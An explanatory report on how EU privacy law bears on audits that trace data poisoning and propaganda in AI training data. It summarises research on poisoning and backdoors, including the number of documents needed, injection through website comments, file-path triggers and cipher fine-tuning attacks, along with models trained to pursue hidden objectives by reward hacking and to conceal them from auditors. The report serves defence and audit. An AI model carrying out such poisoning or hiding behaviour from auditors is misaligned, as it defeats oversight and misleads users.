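# Privacy law and audits of AI training data: tracing who and what shaped a model

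## What is a training-data audit, and which privacy rules apply to it?

A training-data audit examines the data used to train an AI model, and the records about that data, to find out what or who influenced the model's behaviour. Besides web pages, developers use licensed collections, conversations with users, ratings by paid workers and text that other models wrote. People produced much of this data, often writing about other people, so anyone who keeps, searches or shares it for an audit has to consider privacy law. In the EU, that mainly means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

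Suppose a chatbot, when asked in English whose territory Crimea is, keeps giving the Russian government's answer. An auditor would want to know which text produced the answer, where it appeared, when the developer collected it and who wrote it. The text's provenance, meaning the records of its source, collection date, author and any changes made to it, could answer these questions.

A model's training data can tilt toward governments without anyone planning it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training language models. Russian outlets supplied 8.26 million of the English-language pages, more than those of any country except the United States. State media make up well under 1% of English web text, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur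 ones. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump in that share occurred because many independent broadcasters had begun to block the crawlers, while most controlled outlets had not.

The auditor also has to check whether the training data caused the slant, because many chatbots look up web pages while they answer and the slant may come from those pages. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. The study attributed this difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages, which an audit of the training data would have missed.

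A model that seems to favour a company calls for the same care. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company that matched whichever identity the experimenters had just assigned them. When told they were "Kingo", a fictional model, they preferred Kingo's fictional maker. A marketing campaign hidden in the training data can't explain a preference for a company that doesn't exist. Not all models favour their makers, either. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), two GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini showed a slight preference against Google.

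### How data enter a model, and who keeps the records

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form provided with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 give a fair idea of the sources. Each model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

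Most of the public text comes from web crawls. Both companies use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and both run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Anyone can search Common Crawl, but only the developer has its own crawler's logs and knows which pages it finally used. The website may also hold the account details or internet address behind a post. Those records matter when the suspect text is a stranger's comment on an ordinary site, because an auditor can learn little about the author from the site's name. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) investigates this kind of third-party content as a way into training data.

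Developers then filter the data, removing spam, duplicates and material they do not want a model to learn from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports filtering Russian-language text by topic and removing websites under EU sanctions, among them the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Usually only the developer knows what its filters discarded and how many copies of a text remain. Many copies can remain because some filters are limited. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, and Li and colleagues calculate that a stricter rule would cut their 118 million articles to 58 million.

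Developers also buy or license private datasets, and the seller may know more than the developer about where a text came from. The same is true of much of the data for fine-tuning, a later round of training on smaller sets of chosen examples. OpenAI and its vendors have experienced professionals write some of these examples as samples of real office work.

People also rate a model's answers, and developers train on the ratings. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* lists AI trainers, employees and red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) as sources of human feedback. Anthropic engages such workers through outside platforms, according to a system card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas. The developer then has the ratings, while the platform probably holds the workers' names and payment details. An auditor who suspects a group of raters of pushing a model toward some view would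 need both sets of records.

Users are simpler to trace, because the developer tends to hold the account, the text and the time. OpenAI trains on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic trains on the chats of users who allow it, and on feedback that they send through buttons in the product. These user records are the best evidence of provenance in the process and also the most intimate.

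Finally, developers train models on the output of other models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 and some unnamed internal and third-party models to write training material for GPT-5.5. If the slant came from GPT-5.4, the auditor has to repeat the audit on GPT-5.4's training data.

Outsiders learn little of this from the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed 39 of them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the form asks for this. *Claude Opus 5*, AIAL's evaluation of Anthropic's summary, reports that the summary also omits the models that generated synthetic data.

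### Why public web text can be personal data

The GDPR applies to personal data, which is any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a textbook chapter on the regulation, explains that this includes opinions as well as facts, that the information need not be private or sensitive, and that the definition excludes companies and the dead. For example, a living correspondent's byline is personal data, but the name of the state broadcaster they work for is not.

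"Could identify" covers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. The standard case is *Breyer*, which concerned a website that logged its visitors' changing internet addresses. The site could not link an address to a person by itself, but German law gave it a way to get the missing information from the internet provider, for instance in criminal proceedings after a cyberattack. The EU's Court of Justice therefore held that the addresses were personal data. By the same reasoning, a forum post under a nickname can be personal data. An auditor who is trying to find out who wrote a text will find it hard to argue that nobody is likely to identify the writer.

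Privacy law still applies to personal data that has been published. Clearview AI scraped publicly accessible photographs to build a face-search engine, and the Italian, Greek, French and UK regulators all fined it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy regulators agree common guidance, released its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation in July. The draft applies the GDPR to any personal data in a collection scraped for AI training, even if most of the collection is about nobody in particular. The EDPB acknowledges that a developer may struggle to say exactly whose data it has. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its training data "may incidentally include personal information".

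Developers can pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. This lowers the risk to people, but the data generally remain personal data.

Most of the legal duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data for a controller, on that controller's documented instructions. If a developer hires a firm to scrape certain sites, the developer will generally be the controller and the firm may be its processor. If the developer uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped, the EDPB in principle treats the developer and the scraper as separate controllers, each for its own processing. Two organisations that decide together why and how to process the data are joint controllers.

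The draft is about scraping, but the definitions also apply to audits. A consultancy that searches a dataset on the developer's instructions is most likely a processor. A university group that sets its own questions and chooses which records to examine looks like a controller and needs its own legal justification. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

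### The rules

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles. Processing, which means more or less anything done with data, must be lawful, fair and transparent, so people should be able to learn who is using their data and why. Purpose limitation stops a controller from using data in a way incompatible with the stated purposes for which it collected them. Under data minimisation, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, though the EDPB says this does not rule out training on very large volumes. Accuracy requires the controller to keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date. Storage limitation lets it keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Integrity and confidentiality requires it to guard data against leaks, loss and tampering. Under accountability, the controller must be able to show that it has complied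 with all the other principles.

Some of these principles help an auditor. For accuracy, the EDPB recommends that developers record when they scraped each item. For transparency, it considers it good practice to publish the domain names and addresses of scraped pages in searchable form, with the date or period of collection. These measures would answer two of the auditor's four questions, where and when. Minimisation and storage limitation most restrict the auditor's ability to answer the question of who.

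Article 6 also requires every use of personal data, including its use in an audit, to have one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Companies that scrape the web mostly rely on legitimate interests, as OpenAI does. This basis holds only if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest.

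Two kinds of data get stricter treatment. Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, such as data revealing political opinions, religion or health, unless a listed exception applies. Under Article 10, only official authorities may process data on criminal convictions and offences, unless EU or national law authorises the processing with safeguards. An investigation into propaganda can easily involve both kinds, since the texts may reveal their authors' politics and the auditor may accuse a named person of a crime in their notes.

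Other barriers have little to do with privacy. A developer may treat its mix of sources as a trade secret, copyright may restrict copying a dataset, and a contract with a data supplier may forbid showing it to anyone. Website terms can also ban scraping, and a developer facing a lawsuit over its sources has a reason to say little about them. Reddit, as AIAL notes, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. These barriers are easy to confuse with privacy law. For example, the GDPR is a poor excuse for leaving website names out of the public summaries, because a news site's domain is hardly ever personal data and the EDPB wants developers to publish lists of such names.

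### Three ways privacy law can stop an audit

Privacy law sometimes forbids an audit. Suppose a research group asks a developer for a million users' chats so that it can sort the users by political opinion and identify propagandists. Even if the cause is good, the developer must refuse unless an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR applies. If none does, the group would have to redesign its audit or wait for the law to change.

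In other cases the audit would be lawful, but someone has already deleted the evidence because of privacy law. The EDPB's draft counts the early deletion of unnecessary personal data among the measures that can help a developer justify scraping. Under the draft, developers who collect special-category data by accident are expected to delete it "immediately after the collection or as soon as it is identified". A political post with its author's name attached is the sort of record that a developer would delete and an auditor would look for. Similarly, Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, point out that companies that minimise sensitive attributes find it harder to check whether their personalised products treat people fairly. To make a later audit possible, somebody has to decide to keep the records before there is any suspicion,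 when it is hardest to explain why they are necessary.

A lawful audit may also never begin because nobody at the company is sure that it is lawful. Biega and Finck complained in 2021 that practitioners lacked concrete guidelines on minimisation and purpose limitation. *AI Meets the GDPR* found it still unclear whether scraping public data counts as reusing the data or collecting it anew, and the answer determines which legal tests apply. The EDPB's draft is about private companies that scrape the web to train models, so a lawyer advising on an audit must argue from it by analogy. Better guidance could fix this without any change to the GDPR. An outsider can seldom tell which of these situations it has met, because the company can cite the GDPR in all of them, and also when its real worry is a copyright suit.

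## What does tracing a poisoning or manipulation campaign require?

How far privacy law obstructs an audit depends on which records the auditor needs, and that depends on how someone influenced the model. The deliberate method is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the model behaves. A poisoner may want the model to adopt a general slant, such as the Russian government's view of Crimea, or to have a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a user's question.

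### How much poison is enough

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to manipulate a model, even when the rest of its training text is vastly larger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

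An auditor cannot rely on sampling to find the 250 poisoned documents. If a training set holds 3 billion documents, a random sample of a million will most likely include none of the poisoned ones. Someone has to search the whole set, including the personal data of many people who have nothing to do with the attack.

Even if 250 documents can plant a backdoor, it doesn't follow that 250 articles could turn a chatbot pro-Russian. The poisoned documents are the only training data that show what follows a meaningless trigger phrase, whereas a great many pages discuss who owns Crimea. A backdoor can also fade. Souly and colleagues gave a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

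*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes experiments in which researchers wrote short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the web text used to train models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When this material made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model preferred the promoted company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. At 0.001%, the difference was still 11 points. The researchers then gave the models instruction tuning, a shorter round of training on clean examples that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This reduced the largest model's 19-point difference to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the bias, with its difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

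If that trend continued, the much larger commercial models would lose nearly all of such a bias. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three models, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. A company's name in a file path triggered the backdoor, which made the model run a program the attacker had chosen. Given 32 attempts at each task, the model with 4 billion parameters ran the program at least once in 92.7% of tasks, and the model with 0.6 billion in only 13.1%. With a more artificial trigger, a string of rare characters, the rate for the larger model was 10.5%.

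The two teams used different poison, models and measures, so it is hard to say why larger models were less vulnerable in one study and more vulnerable in the other. An auditor can't assume that later training has removed the poison. Nor can they infer much from good test results, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

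### Why a domain name is not enough

Poison also has to get into the training data in the first place. One way in is the comment section of somebody else's website. The researchers behind *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing. They took the archived copies, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the tools that developers of open models use to extract and filter text. About 71.9% of the comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then got through the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data:

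$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013, \text{ or } 0.13\%$$

This estimate depends on a single open set of filters, and a commercial developer's could be stricter or looser. If it is right, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final training set would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. The researchers consider that feasible with automated posting. Posting on that scale would also help an investigator, because the attacker would probably reuse some accounts, internet addresses or phrases.

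Finding the website a text came from does not identify the person who posted it there as a comment. Suppose the auditor finds that the Crimea text was a comment under a football report on a regional newspaper's website. The domain name identifies the newspaper, which had no part in the campaign and is arguably one of its victims. The developer's own records may not even show that the text was a comment, since the usual filters treat a page as one document and do not separate the article from the comments below it. To identify the commenter, the auditor needs the newspaper's records. These may hold very little, since the researchers found that a significant share of the pages with comments accept them from people who have not logged in.

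The searchable lists of domains that the EDPB recommends would help with state broadcasters and other sites that publish their own material, but they would often identify the wrong party for comments, forums and paid press releases.

### Evidence from real campaigns

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in April 2026, is one of the few public attempts to find a real campaign in training material. The lab searched Common Crawl for pages from the pro-Russian Pravda network. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

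This shows that the pages were available to developers. To test whether a model had learned from propaganda in the archive, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been trained as a chatbot, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. When the article was a January 2023 piece by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived this article at least 17 times in 2023.

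DFRLab could not properly test the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. The lab nevertheless concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. This conclusion seems fair for RT, at least for one article and one model, but the evidence so far shows only that Pravda's articles are in the archive.

A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but the lab's negative results prove little. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model could not reproduce them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on each page only once or twice and not memorised it. In the second case, the pages could still have slightly shifted the model's answers.

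Common Crawl captured little of the text from the third campaign in the audit, a network of Chinese public relations firms called Glassbridge, because the network's pages load their text through a script and the crawler doesn't run scripts. However, Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases in plain HTML. Llama could complete one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN nearly verbatim, and it recalled phone numbers and addresses from some of the releases. An auditor who looked only at the domain would have identified the distributor of the CGTN release but could easily have missed its author.

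Archived text reveals little about anyone's intentions, and the best evidence of them so far comes from a leak. The Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. According to a planning document from January, the project had created 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The document also set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Other files contained a proposal for an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia.

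The German plan did not name its websites, so an outsider can't look them up in Common Crawl. The Bloomberg report gives no example of a model that learned from those sites. A contractor also has a reason to exaggerate to a paying client. Still, the files show that at least one sanctioned agency sees AI models as an audience.

Attributing a campaign takes a lot of evidence, as the journalists' checks on the leak show. European officials and researchers judged the files genuine from their content and style. The journalists used historical domain records to confirm that 42 websites in the agency's screenshots had existed. Almost all had used a single Russian internet address that also appeared in the files. A spreadsheet of user names and emails let the journalists link a nickname in the agency's chats to an official in the Kremlin's communications directorate. Hardly any of this evidence would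 be in a model's training data. What a web crawl did capture could have misled an auditor, since the Armenian proposal called for hosting the site in Turkey to conceal that Russians were running it.

### Training or live search?

There is a good deal of evidence that chatbots pick up propaganda mostly through live search, so a sceptic could object that this attention to training data is misplaced. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' study of Latvia's election found no increase in citations of hostile-state sources as the vote approached, though a campaign timed to the election should have produced one. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most went to Russian state media and institutions that operated openly. Among Russian-language answers about Sweden's election, 20.9% still cited hostile-state sources, which also suggests that the search systems cite them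 routinely.

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found that almost one-fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video about a US Senate candidate that appeared on 20 October 2026. By 2 November, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its claims. Developers do not normally retrain a model within two weeks, so the tools probably found the claims through live search.

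The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models with web search repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. The questions were about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media hardly touch, so the rate for ordinary questions is presumably much lower. The researchers then tried to remove the suspected cause by blocking 191 sites. These sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 comparable answers, and the block reduced that to one. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim as before (10 and 13 of the 34, too few to show a difference). The same claims may have reached the model through sites that were not on the list, or the model may tend to agree with them anyway.

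The objection is right about most of the slanted answers researchers have caught. But studies that count citations can only find slant that comes with a citation, and slant a model absorbed in training usually has none. The remedies also differ. DFRLab points out that a developer can block a bad domain from live search immediately, but may have to retrain a model to remove something from it.

An auditor can often separate the two causes easily by asking the same question with web search switched off and checking whether the claim predates the model's training cutoff. If search is the cause, the evidence is the log of the assistant's searches and the pages it retrieved. That log is part of a particular user's conversation, so auditing live search raises its own privacy questions.

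### From an answer back to a text

If the slant persists without search, the auditor has to find the responsible text among billions of documents. The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the Allen Institute for AI built to do this for its OLMo models, whose training data it publishes. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

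The tool is fast because its developers sort the training data in advance. They take the string of text that begins at each position in the data and sort all these strings like dictionary entries, so the tool can jump to where any given phrase would be. For each position in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual runs, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the answer. For most web pages, the user can also see the original address.

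Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching training document as the cause of an answer. If a chatbot says that "Crimea is an integral part of Russia", the tool may return Russian state media, a history forum and a Ukrainian article that quotes the phrase to refute it. Any search tool that can find a propagandist's sentences in the training data can also find other people's, and Liu and colleagues warn that this one could expose personal information.

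Matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables.

Verbatim matching did well on short passages of about seven tokens, because few of them contained a changed name. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the changed names broke the text into fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. A propagandist who has an AI model reword each article would presumably cause the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that verbatim matching suits memorised facts but can't explain how a model combined several sources. The training data may also contain no matching text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers taught a model a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training data, by poisoning less than 0.005% of that data with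 other text.

A second family of methods estimates influence directly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the quantity of interest as the change in a model's output if a training example were missing or had a different weight. The obvious way to measure it is to remove the example, train the model again and compare. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls such repeated retraining infeasible even for moderately sized models, so researchers approximate it with a formula called an influence function:

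$$I(z, a) = -\nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

*z* is a training document and *a* is the suspicious answer. *L* is the loss, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. The gradient, ∇*L*, describes how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. *H* describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. The score estimates how the loss on the answer would have changed if the document had counted for slightly more in training. A negative score means the document made the answer more likely.

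The formula takes a lot of computation and storage, because it needs a gradient for every training document, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Researchers therefore compress the gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) cuts the storage by up to a factor of 20 compared with an earlier method, and has been applied to models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its largest training set contained 3.8 million examples, though, while OLMoTrace searches more than 800 times as many documents. For now, an auditor would probably have to narrow down the suspect documents by other means before calculating their influence.

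The scores are also unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on large networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring documents on seven models and five tasks. Methods of the same type, such as those that use gradients, agreed moderately well, but methods of different types agreed little, and how much depended on the task. A high score is therefore a good reason to read a document but weak grounds for accusing its author. An auditor who already suspects someone could also try several methods and report the one that supports the suspicion, so it would be wise to choose the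 method beforehand.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes poisoning forensics, a more specialised task in which an investigator starts from a compromised output and works back to the training examples whose removal would undo the attack. Finding only some of them may not be enough. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which even a fairly simple attack survived when researchers deleted a random half of the manipulated examples and retrained the model, but disappeared when they deleted all of them.

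Much of this forensic work concerns models that sort inputs into categories, where a wrong label is easy to recognise. Deciding when a chatbot's summary of a war counts as compromised is much harder.

Some researchers have tried to identify the contributors behind an attack as well as the training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) deals with systems in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their changes to the model. The server stores each participant's changes at intervals and uses them after an attack to work out who was responsible. *UTrace* (2024) also addresses forensics for collaborative training on private data. These systems have a list of participants and a plan, made in advance, to record what each one sends, but text from the open web comes with no such list or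 records.

### What an auditor can learn without the training data

An outside auditor may have access to a model but not to its training data. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test what such an auditor could find. The auditor in their tests can inspect the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found one. A cruder method, which tried about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments and ranked them by how often they set off the misbehaviour, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and a real auditor couldn't be sure it was there.

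In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (seeking high scores in training instead of doing what people want), and asked four teams of human auditors to discover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams did. They then built a larger test for automated auditors, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

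The automated auditor was a language model that could not read the training data. It could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the models that the researchers had trained most thoroughly to conceal their behaviour, the average across tools was 22.2%. A more capable auditor might do better, but at these rates, failing to find a hidden behaviour is weak evidence that a model has none.

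Access to the training data can help auditors detect an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an automated auditor that can read the examples used in fine-tuning. One attack had taught a model to give harmful answers in a cipher. The auditor read three of the training examples, learned the cipher, and used it to ask the model a dangerous question, which the model answered. Harmful models looked relatively safe when tested with standard safety questions. The auditor detected all eight kinds of attack in the study, but it made mistakes, partly because some harmless fine-tuning had weakened a model by accident.

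Three examples were enough here because the fine-tuning set was small and full of ciphers. Three pages of a web crawl are unlikely to be enough. But with fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors and users, an auditor may learn more from reading a few records than from extensive testing of the model.

### When harmless text carries a trait

Sometimes even reading every record would not help. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, it sometimes started to favour cats as well, even though the training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

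The effect extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers trained students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A teacher that liked dolphins raised the student's preference for them by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A human reviewer or a filter for suspicious content would have had no reason to remove these paraphrases.

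Influence estimates do not depend on the meaning of a text, so they might find what a reader can't. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on three models, using preferences for several animals in each. In one of the best cases, a model's preference for dogs, the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens had the same effect as the entire training set. The scores were much less useful for the same model's preference for elephants, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they scored whole examples instead of single tokens, the method did almost nothing for one of the three models. Another technique usually worked better on single tokens, but it requires comparison models with other preferences, which an auditor could hardly build without knowing the attacker's aim.

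It is unclear how common subliminal learning is outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters. Most of the evidence also comes from cases where the teacher and student started as the same model. A propagandist who floods the web with text from a different model would probably achieve little through subliminal learning. The greater risk is that a developer trains on the output of its own models or closely related ones.

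For that case, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking provenance and testing the teacher directly. The auditor would need to know which model and version produced a batch of text, and under what instructions. If the teacher has the trait, it hardly matters that the numbers look harmless. These records mostly describe software and contain little personal data, but identifying the employee or customer who wrote the instructions would require personal data.

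### Five levels of tracing

Tracing can go to five levels of detail, and not every audit needs all of them. For the comment about Crimea on the newspaper's website, the content shows what the model was trained on, and the domain shows where it was posted. If the crawl date falls before the model was trained, and hundreds of copies appeared on unrelated sites in the same week, this already looks like a campaign. A developer that only wants to clean its data could stop there. To show that one operator posted the copies, the auditor needs account records from the websites, which may have had to delete them. To show who that operator is, the auditor would probably need something like the leaked files from Moscow, and would have to comply with the rules on naming people.

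Investigators don't have to work through the levels in order. They may start from a known account and look for its posts in the training data, and a leak can supply a name before anyone has found a poisoned document. But the further down the table auditors go, the more they depend on information about particular people.

| Level | Question it answers | Personal data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Which text changed the model's behaviour? | The names, opinions and contact details that happen to be in the text, including those of uninvolved people whose documents the search covers |
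| Domain | On which website did the text appear, and who runs the site? | Usually none for the website's name; the owner's name and contact details if a private person runs it |
| Time | When did the text appear, and when did the developer collect it? | Usually none for crawl dates; the time of an individual post, which can help to identify its author |
| Account | Which account posted the text, and did the same operator post elsewhere? | User names, email addresses, internet addresses, login times and posting history |
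| Named person | Who wrote the text, ordered it or paid for it? | Real names, employers, payments and private messages, which may reveal political opinions or suspected crimes |

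## Does purpose limitation allow training data to be reused for an audit?

A developer that searches an old training set for poisoned text is using personal data for something other than training, perhaps years after collecting it. Purpose limitation probably allows this if the developer does the search itself, looks for text instead of people, and deletes its working copy afterwards. The argument for allowing it is weaker if the developer sorts people by their opinions or passes their data to someone else.

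The legal test comes from Article 6(4) of the GDPR and the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a case about a Hungarian internet provider. The controller must first ask whether the audit falls within a purpose it had stated by the time it collected the data. If it does, purpose limitation allows the audit. If it doesn't, the controller must ask whether the audit is compatible with the stated purpose. An incompatible audit can go ahead only with people's consent or under an EU or national law that permits it.

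If a developer collected a dataset unlawfully, showing that an audit is compatible with the original purpose doesn't make the reuse lawful. Under recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the controller must first have met all the requirements for the original processing. A developer unsure whether an old web scrape was legal may therefore be unable to rely on compatibility to audit the data.

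### Is checking the data part of building the model?

The simplest argument for an audit is that nobody can build a sound model from corrupted data, so looking for poison was already part of the purpose. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB gives this some support by accepting that developing a model can include using personal data to avoid bias and errors, provided that the developer has clearly and specifically identified this within its purpose and that other data would not suffice. A search for poison easily meets the second condition, because a synthetic dataset would not contain the poison. The EDPB's draft on web scraping also recommends that developers validate data before training, for example by checking random samples for factual accuracy.

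Identifying the check clearly enough is harder. A notice that lists only "developing and improving our models" may well be too vague, since the EDPB tells regulators to expect some detail, such as the type of model and what it is supposed to do. The CJEU requires controllers to identify their purposes by the time they collect the data, so a developer that first suspects a problem in 2026 can't retroactively add the check to its 2023 notice.

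The argument therefore works well for checking new data before training and less well for searching an old dataset two years after the model's release. It works worst for tracing the account behind a post, because identifying the account does little to improve the model once the developer has removed the text. For future data, developers could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating from the start that they check for manipulation, including after release.

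### Do the GDPR's security duties cover poisoning?

A developer might also argue that the GDPR already requires it to look for tampering. Article 5(1)(f) sets out the principle of integrity and confidentiality, and Article 32 requires controllers to test their security measures regularly.

But these security duties protect personal data, and a poisoned model can be wrong even when everyone's data are safe. If a propagandist publishes 250 articles and the developer's crawler collects them, nobody has broken into a system, and no one's record has been lost, altered or exposed. The chatbot may then give a false answer about Crimea, but the duties don't require its answers to be true.

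Some attacks threaten personal data. An intruder might break into the developer's storage and change the records. A backdoor might make a model reveal personal data it has memorised, or run an attacker's program on a computer that holds customer files, as the one Hu and colleagues planted could have. The security duties give a developer good reason to investigate such attacks, as far as protecting the data requires.

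An audit needs a legal basis as well as an acceptable purpose, and security can also matter for that basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, final since November, list information security as one context in which a controller may consider relying on legitimate interests.

### The Digi case

After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a leading Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000) for breaching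 both purpose limitation and storage limitation.

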